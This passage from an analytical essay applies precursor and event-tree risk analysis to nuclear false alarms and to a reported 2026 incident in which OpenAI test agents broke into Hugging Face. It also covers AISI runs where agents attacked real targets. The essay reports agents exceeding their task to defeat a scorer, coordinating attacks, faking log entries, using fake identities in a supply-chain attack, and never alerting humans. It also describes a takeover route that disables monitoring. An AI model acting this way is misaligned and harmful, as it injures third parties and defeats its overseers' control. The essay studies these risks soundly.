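All of these false alarms are near-misses. To apply the central rule of precursor analysis to the 1983 alarm, an analyst would treat the satellites as having failed and assign the radars, the duty officer and the Soviet leaders their ordinary probabilities of failing. Those probabilities are hard to determine.

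### Three conferences and a decision

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates how often the United States or Russia would launch because it wrongly believed the other had attacked. The paper uses a fault tree, which starts from the disaster and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it.

The tree follows NORAD's procedure. When one sensor system reports a possible attack, staff hold a missile display conference. If a second system confirms the report, they hold a threat assessment conference. If they then have high confidence in the warning, they call a missile attack conference, and the president has to decide whether to launch before the missiles arrive.

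From 1977 to 1983, NORAD held between 43 and 255 display conferences a year, 999 in all. It held six threat assessment conferences, two in each of three years. The United States is not known to have held a missile attack conference, so the false alarms caused by the training tape and the chip went no further than threat assessment conferences. In their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), Barrett and colleagues rate the 1983 Soviet alarm as roughly equivalent to a threat assessment conference and the 1995 rocket as roughly equivalent to a missile attack conference.

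The model also separates calm periods from crises. In a crisis, an alarm from a single sensor system can be enough if staff haven't explained it in time. The chance that it stays unexplained is

P(unresolved) = e^(−w/y)

where w is the time available for a decision and y is the average time needed to resolve an alarm, about 3.5 minutes. Russia might have 16 minutes if the alarm indicates a missile from the continental United States, which leaves about 1 alarm in 100 unresolved. For a missile from a submarine near its coast it has less than a minute. With half a minute, 87 alarms in 100 would be unresolved.

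| Input | Value in the model | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Display conferences | 43 to 255 a year | US counts, 1977–1983 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 0 or 2 a year | US counts, 1977–1983 |
| US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | The Cuban missile crisis, or up to three possible crises in 50 years |
| Alarm goes from threat assessment to attack conference | Lower the more alarms have stopped there | A formula for events that have not happened |
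| Leaders launch in a calm period | One in three on average | The same formula and one case, in 1995 |
| Leaders launch in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely | No cases |

NORAD stopped publishing its alarm counts in the mid-1980s, so the model applies thirty-year-old American figures to 2013 and to Russia as well.

A computer drew values from these ranges 10,000 times. The mean probability of inadvertent nuclear war was 0.02 a year and the median was 0.009. The 90 percent range ran from 0.0002 to 0.07, or from one war in 5,000 years to one in 14. In a second version, which assumed that leaders never believe an alarm in a calm period, the mean fell to 0.01 and the range widened to between 0.00001 and 0.05. The top of that range is 5,000 times the bottom. By comparison, the range for Davis-Besse covered a factor of about ten.

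### Would they have launched?

More data could improve several of these inputs. NORAD could release its newer counts, for example. No archive, however, contains the rate at which leaders launch after a convincing false alarm. For that branch, Barrett and colleagues start by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjust for the number of times, n, that leaders could have launched and did not:

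f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ

The average of this distribution is 1/(n + 2), which is one half with no cases and one third with one case. Under this model, then, a leader who faces a serious false alarm in peacetime has a one in three chance of starting a nuclear war. That estimate depends almost entirely on the starting assumption, because the only observation behind it is that the Russian leadership did not start a war in 1995.

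A short calculation shows how much depends on it. Barrett and colleagues assume that the systems they model had been in place for 37 years, and one alarm in that time reached a country's leaders. That is a rate of 1/37, or 0.027 a year. Multiplying by one third gives 0.009, close to the 0.01 that calm periods contribute to the mean in the full model. If only the launch probability changes, the results are:

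| Chance that leaders launch | Annual probability of war | Chance that the 1995 alarm ends peacefully |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.014 | 50% |
| 0.33 | 0.009 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 0.0003 | 99% |
| 0.001 | 0.00003 | 99.9% |

The annual probability varies by a factor of 500 across the rows, and what happened in 1995 would be unsurprising if any of them were correct. A historian who thinks no sane president would launch on a warning alone could choose the last row, while one who has studied how little time the president would have could choose the second.

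The same branch determines c for a single alarm. At the average American rate, one country would have held about 32 threat assessment conferences in 37 years. If none had gone further, the formula would give the next one a 1 in 34 chance of reaching the leaders. Multiplying that by one third gives the 1983 alarm a c of about 0.01, ten times the NRC's threshold for a significant precursor. But Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner that month, and an analyst could reasonably call the period a crisis. In a crisis, the satellite alarm alone might have been enough to reach the leaders, and their average chance of launching would rise to one half, so c could be as high as 0.5, about fifty times higher.

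Barrett and colleagues tested their result against history. After 37 years without an inadvertent war, an annual probability above 0.08 can be rejected with 95 percent confidence. Their mean estimate of 0.02 is consistent with that record, but so is almost any lower value. The chance of 37 years without such a war is 47 percent at an annual probability of 0.02 and 99 percent at 0.0002.

### Hellman's estimate, and a model without one

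Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, had used a different method in 2008. He considered only wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba. He explains the calculation in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2012). Three events in 50 years could have started such a crisis, which is 6 percent a year. One of the three did, so he multiplied by one third and estimated the chance of a crisis at 2 percent a year.

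The third step is the chance that a crisis like the one in 1962 leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and here Hellman also ran out of data. He turned to the people who had been in the room. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, thought they were about 1 percent, and Douglas Dillon, another adviser, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman used 10 to 50 percent. His published result for full-scale war, Hellman reports, was 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year, which implies another 10 to 50 percent for the last step:

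0.06 × 1/3 × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) = 0.0002 to 0.005

With Bundy's 1 percent, the lower end would be 0.00002. Hellman discounted Bundy and Dillon because neither knew in 1962 that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons. Kennedy didn't know either, so if his odds were sensible given what he knew, they may have been too low. But they may not have been sensible, since none of the three men had seen enough such crises to learn how they usually end.

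Hellman treats his range as a lower bound because it leaves out every crisis that doesn't involve Cuba. In a later chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, he puts the total risk at around 1 percent a year. He suggests that about 25 percent would be a reasonable estimate of the chance that one submarine would have used its torpedo, since one of the two officers involved reportedly wanted to. This is very weak evidence for a probability, and historians dispute the incident itself.

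Partly because of that dispute, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) give no probability in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*. Their model is much broader than the earlier ones, with 14 scenarios and a list of 60 historical incidents. To turn the list into an estimate, they would have needed to know how close each incident came to war. In one account, the submarine's captain ordered the torpedo readied and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In another, the crew never came close to firing it. Baum and colleagues, two of whom had helped produce the 2013 estimate, concluded that any figure would involve considerable guesswork and would probably be quite wrong.

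### Ten alarms, no war

People draw opposite lessons from the same list of alarms. Hellman compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war, and every toss so far has come up tails. He argues that if the coin sometimes teetered on its edge before falling, we should think heads more likely than if it had always landed flat. Others conclude that the barriers held each time an alarm tested them. Baum and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Lewis and others that found many incidents came quite close to nuclear war, and a 2017 paper in which Tertrais argues that no incident since 1945 has come close.

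Bayes' rule shows how far the second reading can go. Suppose ten alarms reach the same barrier and it stops all of them. Beforehand, an analyst thinks it equally likely that the barrier fails one time in 2, in 10, in 100 or in 1,000:

| Barrier's failure rate | Belief before | Chance of stopping all ten | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 35% | 16% |
| 0.01 | 25% | 90% | 40% |
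| 0.001 | 25% | 99% | 44% |

The ten successes lower the average failure rate from 15 percent to 2 percent, a large change that should not be ignored. Almost all of it comes from ruling out the worst barrier and making the second worst less likely. Ten successes can hardly distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 1,000, because either rate would usually produce ten successes. Favouring the better barrier by 20 to 1 would take about 330 stopped alarms.

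Under the starting assumption of Barrett and colleagues, ten stopped alarms lower the average estimate of the barrier's chance of failure from one half to 1/12, or about 8 percent. Lowering it to 1 in 1,000 would take 998 stopped alarms. If an analyst starts out believing the barrier is excellent, the low estimate comes from that belief, because ten alarms would scarcely change it.

False alarms are also evidence about a barrier only if they tested it. The 999 display conferences are good evidence about NORAD's staff, who resolved nearly all of them at the first stage, but no evidence about presidents, who never heard of most of them. For the decision to launch, the sample is one case from a calm period and none from a crisis.

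Both readings can be right, because a newly discovered alarm raises the estimated number of alarms and lowers the estimated danger of each. With the same starting assumption, one survived alarm in 37 years gives an annual risk of 1/37 × 1/3 = 0.009. Ten give 10/37 × 1/12 = 0.023, and a hundred give 0.026. The first few discoveries raise the estimated risk most, and later ones change it little. Barrett and colleagues saw a similar effect in the full model, where cutting the rate of alarms did not cut the risk in proportion.

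Some philosophers object that survivors can't trust their own record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have left nobody to count them. Thomas disputes this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, and Dynomight thinks, in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, that 62 years without nuclear war should modestly lower our estimate of the risk. The objection is weaker for nuclear war than for an event that would certainly kill everyone, since a war could leave survivors with a record to study. The table above doesn't depend on this objection, because ten successes are weak evidence of near-perfect safety even for a barrier whose failure would harm nobody.

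### What the estimates are good for

The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a study Congress required, supports much of the critics' case. The committee found little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war. Leaders' intentions and beliefs add to the uncertainty, a problem that doesn't arise in estimating whether a pump will fail. The committee also considered it unclear how relevant an overall risk figure is to policy. Barrett and colleagues themselves advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends in their results than to the specific outputs. They think some of their inputs are probably too high, though their model also leaves out many ways a war could start.

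Hellman replies that even an estimate within a factor of 10 or 100 can show whether the risk is worth worrying about. If deterrence failed once in 100 million years, nobody would need to worry, whereas at 1 percent a year a child born today would have a less than even chance of avoiding a nuclear war. That is a fair point about policy, provided the evidence can distinguish between the two rates. His own estimates have kept changing. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) compares the risk before the war in Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With a six-chamber revolver, that is about 1 percent a year and then 17 percent. Even at the higher rate, there would be a 58 percent chance of three years without disaster, so an estimate this high is still hard to refute quickly.

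There is more agreement about narrower uses. The National Academies (2024), in the second phase of their study, describe the probability of a scenario as a chain of conditional probabilities, which analysts can update after a false alarm. Scouras, in *Reflections*, wants to combine such models with historical cases and expert judgement because none is enough alone. The 2023 committee saw value in comparing options, and the model of Barrett and colleagues does this quite well. In that model, if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.009 to 0.003 a year, or from 0.003 to 0.0003 in the version where only crises are dangerous.

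In that second version, the chance that leaders launch multiplies the risk both before and after the submarines move. An error in that chance therefore largely cancels out when the two risks are compared, but it still affects c and any award based on c.

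## The break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026: an event tree for an AI incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task on its own, using tools such as a command line. The agents' access would have allowed much more damage than is known to have occurred, so the break-in counts as a near-miss for several worse outcomes. It left much more complete records than any false alarm of nuclear attack.

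Most of the facts come from two reports published in August. The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI's own account, covers the break-in, the warnings before it and the response. The second report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' records. OpenAI did not pay METR for the work, but it could remove non-public information from the report.

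### What the agents reached

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. No model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's runs, so some may be impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

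On 11 July an agent ran its first command on one of Hugging Face's servers. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. By 13 July they had run code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected keys to databases, internal messaging and source code. According to Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the customer content they opened consisted of five datasets, all apparently related to the tests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the company's public models or datasets.

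The agents seem to have been trying to get a better test score. They had already worked out how to calculate the flags, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 said they wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 mentioned solutions or other agents' records. An AI model classified the agents' reasoning, and METR did not inspect the classifications in detail. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. According to METR, OpenAI had not set up the check that the agents were trying to defeat, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags without attacking anyone.

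### How it ended

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time. All eleven that METR ranked as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped by early that morning. METR suspects that some outside process killed them but doesn't know what it was. The remaining agents kept collecting keys and source code until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. It made the connection on 20 July, after an alert about other test agents that had gained administrator access to part of its own cloud systems. It then stopped the test, and by 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model.

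OpenAI had missed earlier chances. On 27 June staff traced an alert to agents exchanging messages and probing the internal network, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal software service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

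Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. Its chief executive later said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

In late September, LASST, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The suit alleges violations of California's anti-hacking and unfair competition laws, and Hugging Face is not a party to it (Business Today, *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*). LASST wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI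 agents hacking again*). As reported, the claims concern what the agents did and how OpenAI supervised them, so the court could decide the case without anyone calculating how close the incident came to something worse.

### Choosing an end state

The NRC settled long ago on core damage as the end state for reactor analyses, but AI incidents have no such convention, so the analyst has to choose one. Three candidates show how much the choice affects the analysis.

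**Third-party harm** could mean that people or companies outside OpenAI lose at least $100 million, for example because agents wipe Hugging Face's systems or corrupt software that its users download. The choice of threshold affects whether the incident counts as a near-miss. If any unauthorized entry counts as serious harm, the end state occurred on 11 July and the incident wasn't a near-miss. Hugging Face's response costs alone might have passed a threshold of $1 million.

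**Escape** could mean that agents keep running for 30 days on computers that OpenAI can't shut off. Hugging Face hosts many models that anyone can download, so agents could have started one of those on a stolen server. An analyst would have to decide in advance whether that counts as escape or whether only a copy of OpenAI's own model does.

**Mass casualties** could mean at least 1,000 deaths, or a lasting loss of human control over governments and armed forces. Of the three, this is clearly the closest to uninsurable harm, though it is also the furthest from anything the agents did.

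Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, writes in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover, compared with the cheating by AI models that was publicly known six months earlier. She describes a route to takeover in which agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, disable the monitoring that could expose it, and draw in each new generation of models. The company hands more and more of its work to these systems, and governments and militaries come to depend on them.

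Her 50 percent measures how far the incident got toward catastrophe, not how likely it was to get there. A climber halfway up a mountain may have almost no chance of reaching the top that day. Most of the route she describes also depends on models that did not exist in July, since she expects agents to become capable of the hidden operation in about six months. Her essay therefore mainly forecasts what a later incident could lead to, whereas c, the conditional probability of catastrophe, concerns what this one could have led to.

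Escape could reasonably serve as the standard end state because, like core damage, it is a fairly definite event that would come before most of the harm people fear. A court would still have to consider the step from escape to actual victims, because damages depend on harm.

### Barriers that failed and barriers that held

All three event trees have the same initiating event, in which agents under test reached the public internet without permission. The table applies the central rule of precursor analysis to each barrier.

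| Barrier | What happened | How the analyst counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards used in public products | OpenAI had switched them off for the test | Failed |
| OpenAI's response to warnings | Staff let the tests continue or restarted them | Failed |
| Training to stay within the task | Over 90 percent of 533 agents joined the attack | Failed; METR measured the rate |
| Hugging Face's outer defences | Agents controlled servers from 11 July | Failed |
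| Agents' restraint once inside | No known destruction | Ordinary chance of failing, unknown |
| Hugging Face's detection and lockout | Access ended on 13 July | Ordinary chance of failing, which experts could estimate |
| End of many agents' runs | Happened on 12 July, cause unexplained | Unknown |

OpenAI had good reason to switch off the product safeguards, because it was measuring what the models could do without them. The reason doesn't affect the calculation, just as it doesn't when a reactor's safety equipment is out of service for planned maintenance.

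The 533 agents had all been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. Some may have taken part only briefly, but the agents' training to stay within the task clearly failed as a barrier. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task, then continued. METR's search found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none did.

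The evidence on whether the agents showed restraint is mixed. One agent held a key that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's running servers but did not use it for that, citing ethical risks. Another proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, and a third vetoed the idea as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access). A Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. But METR found that ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did.

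The mass stop on 12 July is the hardest entry to handle. If an OpenAI control ended those runs because they had gone on too long, the control was a barrier whose reliability engineers could estimate. If a server crash ended them, the stop was luck, and the analyst should include the cases in which 700 agents kept running for several more days. The NRC faced a similar choice at Davis-Besse and treated the cavity's slow growth as luck.

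The incident did not test some protections. On 13 July agents proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, and someone closed the proposal before the change reached the live systems. Because the proposal was marked "do not merge", its closure is only weak evidence that Hugging Face would have caught a harmful change that agents were trying to get accepted.

### An illustrative calculation

Every number in this calculation is illustrative, not a finding by OpenAI, METR or anyone else, and readers can replace any they disagree with. "Estimable" means specialists have relevant experience to draw on, and "unknown" means they have almost none. None of the remaining steps has a measured rate.

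| End state | Further step needed | Evidence | Assumed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party harm | Agents destroy or corrupt something important | Unknown | 0.01 to 0.3 |
| Third-party harm | Nobody stops or reverses it in time | Estimable | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Third-party harm | Losses reach $100 million | Estimable | 0.05 to 0.3 |
| Escape | Agents try to set up a lasting copy elsewhere | Unknown | 0.001 to 0.1 |
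| Escape | They obtain a capable model and computers to run it | Estimable | 0.02 to 0.2 |
| Escape | Nobody manages to shut it off for 30 days | Estimable | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| Mass casualties | All three escape steps, then escaped agents cause the deaths or the loss of control | Last step unknown | 0.0001 to 0.1 for the last step |

For each end state, c is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The lowest value for third-party harm is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.00005, and the highest is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.045. The middle value below is the geometric mean of the two, the same kind of average that the NRC used for the blocked sump at Davis-Besse.

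| End state | Lowest c | Middle c | Highest c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party harm | 0.00005 | 0.0015 | 0.045 |
| Escape | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Mass casualties | 0.0000000001 | 0.0000003 | 0.001 |

For the same incident, the middle value for third-party harm is about 5,000 times the middle value for mass casualties. If the NRC's thresholds applied, the break-in would be a significant precursor to third-party harm, an important precursor to escape, and not a precursor to mass casualties. Two experts who agreed on everything that happened in July could therefore give a court very different figures if they measured the risk of different outcomes.

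The agents' behaviour is the largest source of uncertainty in each tree. For third-party harm, varying only the chance of a destructive act from 0.01 to 0.3 changes c from about 0.0003 to 0.008. For escape, varying only the chance that agents try changes c from 0.00001 to 0.001. For mass casualties, varying only the last step changes c from 0.00000001 to 0.00001, a factor of 1,000. These ranges are assumptions too, but they are wider because nobody has a record of what escaped agents do, whereas security engineers have seen many companies detect and repair break-ins. The decision to launch was likewise the largest source of uncertainty in the models of accidental nuclear war.

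The July incident provides a little evidence about the steps toward escape whose probabilities can be estimated. OpenAI's report describes no attempt to copy the research model's weights, the trained numbers it would need to run elsewhere. The programs that agents left on Hugging Face's servers still depended on instructions from agents running at OpenAI, so the attack would have stalled if OpenAI had ended every run. OpenAI reported the whole model family shut down by 23 July, but then found and stopped another version on 29 July.

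The analyst must also decide where the incident ends. On 19 July agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the first alert. OpenAI treats this activity as separate from the attack on Hugging Face, but the agents used material that earlier agents had left behind. Including this activity would raise the estimated probability of escape, perhaps a lot, because the developer's own systems are closer to the model weights than Hugging Face's are. Precursor analysts favour including connected faults, as they did for Davis-Besse.

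### Why a reactor's tree doesn't transfer

AI analysts have no agreed list of accident paths. Reactor analysts mostly share one, though they have argued for decades about the probabilities. When Cotra published her essay, one reader replied with seven possible routes to a takeover, including engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and a sudden coup by robots. Before investigating, Cotra had expected a few separate escapes and a theft of answer keys. An event tree based on those expectations would have had no branch for 700 agents working together, just as early reactor trees had no branch for a crew switching off working pumps.

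Even with a longer list, multiplying the branch probabilities would be a problem, because an AI agent blocked on one route can look for another, unlike water behind a closed valve. After OpenAI rebuilt its compromised service on 6 July and blocked the known routes, agents reached the internet by another route in under two days. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways.

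The barriers are therefore unlikely to fail independently. Suppose three barriers each stop 90 percent of agents. If their failures are independent, all three fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. But an agent that gets past one barrier has shown that it is unusually capable or persistent. If its chance of passing each of the others is 0.5, the probability that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, which is 25 times higher. Reactor analysts also have to account for common-cause failures, such as a power cut that disables several pumps, but an AI agent can deliberately choose which barrier to attack next.

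The failure rate also depends on the agent's task. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22 percent of ExploitGym but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with more room to reason were more likely to use the board. A rate measured on easy, short tasks could be far too low for long, impossible ones.

Identical copies make the agents' behaviour even harder to estimate. Suppose each of the 700 attackers had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something destructive. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is

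1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰ = 0.50

If all the copies would make the same choice in the same situation, the chance for the whole group stays at 0.001. The truth is presumably somewhere between this and full independence, but the choice between those two assumptions alone changes the result by a factor of 500, more than the illustration's range of 0.01 to 0.3 allows. The lack of destruction would be good evidence of restraint if the 700 agents acted independently, but if they followed one another's lead, they may amount to only a few observations. The agents spread both exploits and vetoes through the message board, which could make the group either more dangerous or safer.

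Models also change too quickly for a long record to build up. The 1982 precursor study covered 432 reactor-years at plants that ran for decades. OpenAI withdrew the main model in this incident within weeks, and its August report already named the next one, Astra. This rapid turnover is a serious obstacle to forecasting but a smaller one to judging a past incident, where only the models involved matter.

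### Full logs and systems that can run again

In other respects, AI incidents are much easier to study than reactor accidents. METR obtained about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, plus more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. From a sample, it estimated that the transcripts covered the agents who wrote well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. No comparable record exists for the Davis-Besse crew who misread the water level in 1977.

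The logs are imperfect evidence. About 7 percent of the transcripts contain faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could have missed subtler ones. METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read much of the material, and found errors in its work. A model's written reasoning also may not show everything that drives its behaviour.

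Investigators can't rerun a president's response to a false alarm under identical conditions, but they could rerun an AI agent's actions to estimate the probabilities of the unknown branches. They could build a copy of Hugging Face's systems, restore an agent to the moment when it held the key that could delete servers, and let it continue 1,000 times. If it deleted servers in 50 runs, the chance of a destructive act from that starting point would be about 5 percent. If it never did, they could be 95 percent confident that the chance was below about 0.3 percent.

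Such an experiment would have weaknesses. An agent might recognize the copy as a simulation and behave differently, and a single agent would not reproduce a group of 700 exchanging messages. The rate could also depend on which moments the investigators chose to restart from. Still, a disputed rate from 1,000 runs would be much better evidence than the ranges assumed above.

OpenAI has done a simpler version of this. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than one-hundredth of its original level when the model ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's public products. The experiments measure how much the missing safeguards mattered, but not what agents without them would have done next. According to The Decoder, METR has said investigations should examine whether agents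 would have behaved even worse in other circumstances. METR's own investigation at OpenAI did not cover that question.

METR couldn't run the main research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and blocked even its own researchers from using it. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented reruns, the best available test of the unknown branches. OpenAI kept saved versions in restricted storage, so reruns are still possible if OpenAI agrees to them or a court can order them.

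## Repeated test runs by the UK AI Security Institute: measuring the missing probabilities

Rerunning an AI agent many times from the same point can let analysts measure a branch probability instead of guessing it. In the illustration for the Hugging Face break-in, the top of the range of c for third-party harm was 900 times the bottom. If agents did something destructive in 5 percent of reruns, and the other two steps kept their assumed ranges, c would lie between 0.00025 and 0.0075, so the top would be 30 times the bottom.

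The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests AI models, published two sets of such counts in 2026. Both come from giving agents hacking tasks repeatedly, and the first set of tests itself became a near-miss.

### 122 runs in July

In July AISI was comparing an old cyber range, a simulated network for agents to break into, with a new one. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. AISI gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block hacking. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named some systems that were off limits, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet.

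In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust. The agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

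One of the barriers that held was a student with no connection to the test. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Sinan Can Demir, of the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the code contained malware. A precursor analyst would estimate the probability that this kind of rescue fails. More test runs wouldn't reveal that probability, because it depends on how often strangers check other people's code.

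AISI's totals allow a rough breakdown by model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.07% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | Below 7% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4% to 15% |

The last column gives the underlying rates compatible with the count at 95 percent confidence. The combined rate of 8 percent is of little use for a particular incident, because Mythos 5 accounts for nine of the ten runs counted and over a third of all runs.

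These ranges also assume that all of a model's runs had the same chance of going wrong and that no run affected another, but neither was true in July. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds, although agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left.

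If, say, seven of the ten runs went wrong only because of what an earlier agent had left, an analyst would exclude those seven, leaving 3 in 115, or 2.6 percent, with a range of about 0.5 to 7 percent. OpenAI has met the same problem in training. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that models in separate runs passed notes to each other through an internal system, which OpenAI thinks can undermine the assumption that training and test examples are independent.

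### How many harmless runs are enough?

None of the 122 runs ended in catastrophe. If each run has a probability p of catastrophe, the chance that n runs all pass without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest value of p that 95 percent confidence allows:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 122 runs it gives 3/122, or about 2.5 percent, so the record is compatible with a catastrophe once in every 40 runs. That probability would be 25 times the NRC's threshold for a significant precursor at a reactor.

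Smaller bounds need far more runs. As a rough guide to the cost, Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives AISI's median cost for a successful run by one recent model on its hardest range as $168.

| Highest rate still plausible | Harmless runs needed | Cost at $168 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $500,000 |
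| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $5 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | $500 million |

A single catastrophe among the runs would raise the last figure to about 4.7 million runs for the same bound.

Investigators need far fewer runs if they test one step of the event tree at a time. If a catastrophe requires three steps, they run the agent from the start and count how often it takes the first. They then restart it from a point where the first step has already happened and count how often it takes the second, and do the same for the third. If about 400 runs of each step pass without the agent taking it, they can be 95 percent confident that the probability of all three steps is less than one in a million. That takes 1,200 runs instead of 3 million. They don't need to assume that the barriers fail independently, because each rate is measured on an agent that has already passed the earlier barriers.

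Finding points to restart from is difficult. If no agent takes the first step in 400 runs, the investigators have to construct the next starting point by hand, and it may not resemble what a real agent would reach. A near-miss provides a real starting point, such as the moment when an agent at Hugging Face held a key that could delete servers. The probabilities of steps that depend on people, like Demir's warning, still have to be estimated from other evidence.

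AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps running tests where an estimate is uncertain and stops where it is precise enough. This would help investigators divide a limited number of runs between branches. In a dispute, the two sides would have to agree on the stopping rule beforehand, since otherwise whoever ran the tests could stop when the count favoured their side.

### The attack in simulation

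After the July incident, AISI tested for the same behaviour without letting agents reach anything real. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the institute used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole scenario. The classifiers were again off. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

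The precision of these percentages depends on the number of runs. With 48 runs per model, 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol would give the same percentages, and the 95 percent ranges would be 17 to 44 percent for Astra and 1 to 17 percent for Sol. With 480 runs per model, the ranges would narrow to 25 to 33 percent and 4 to 9 percent.

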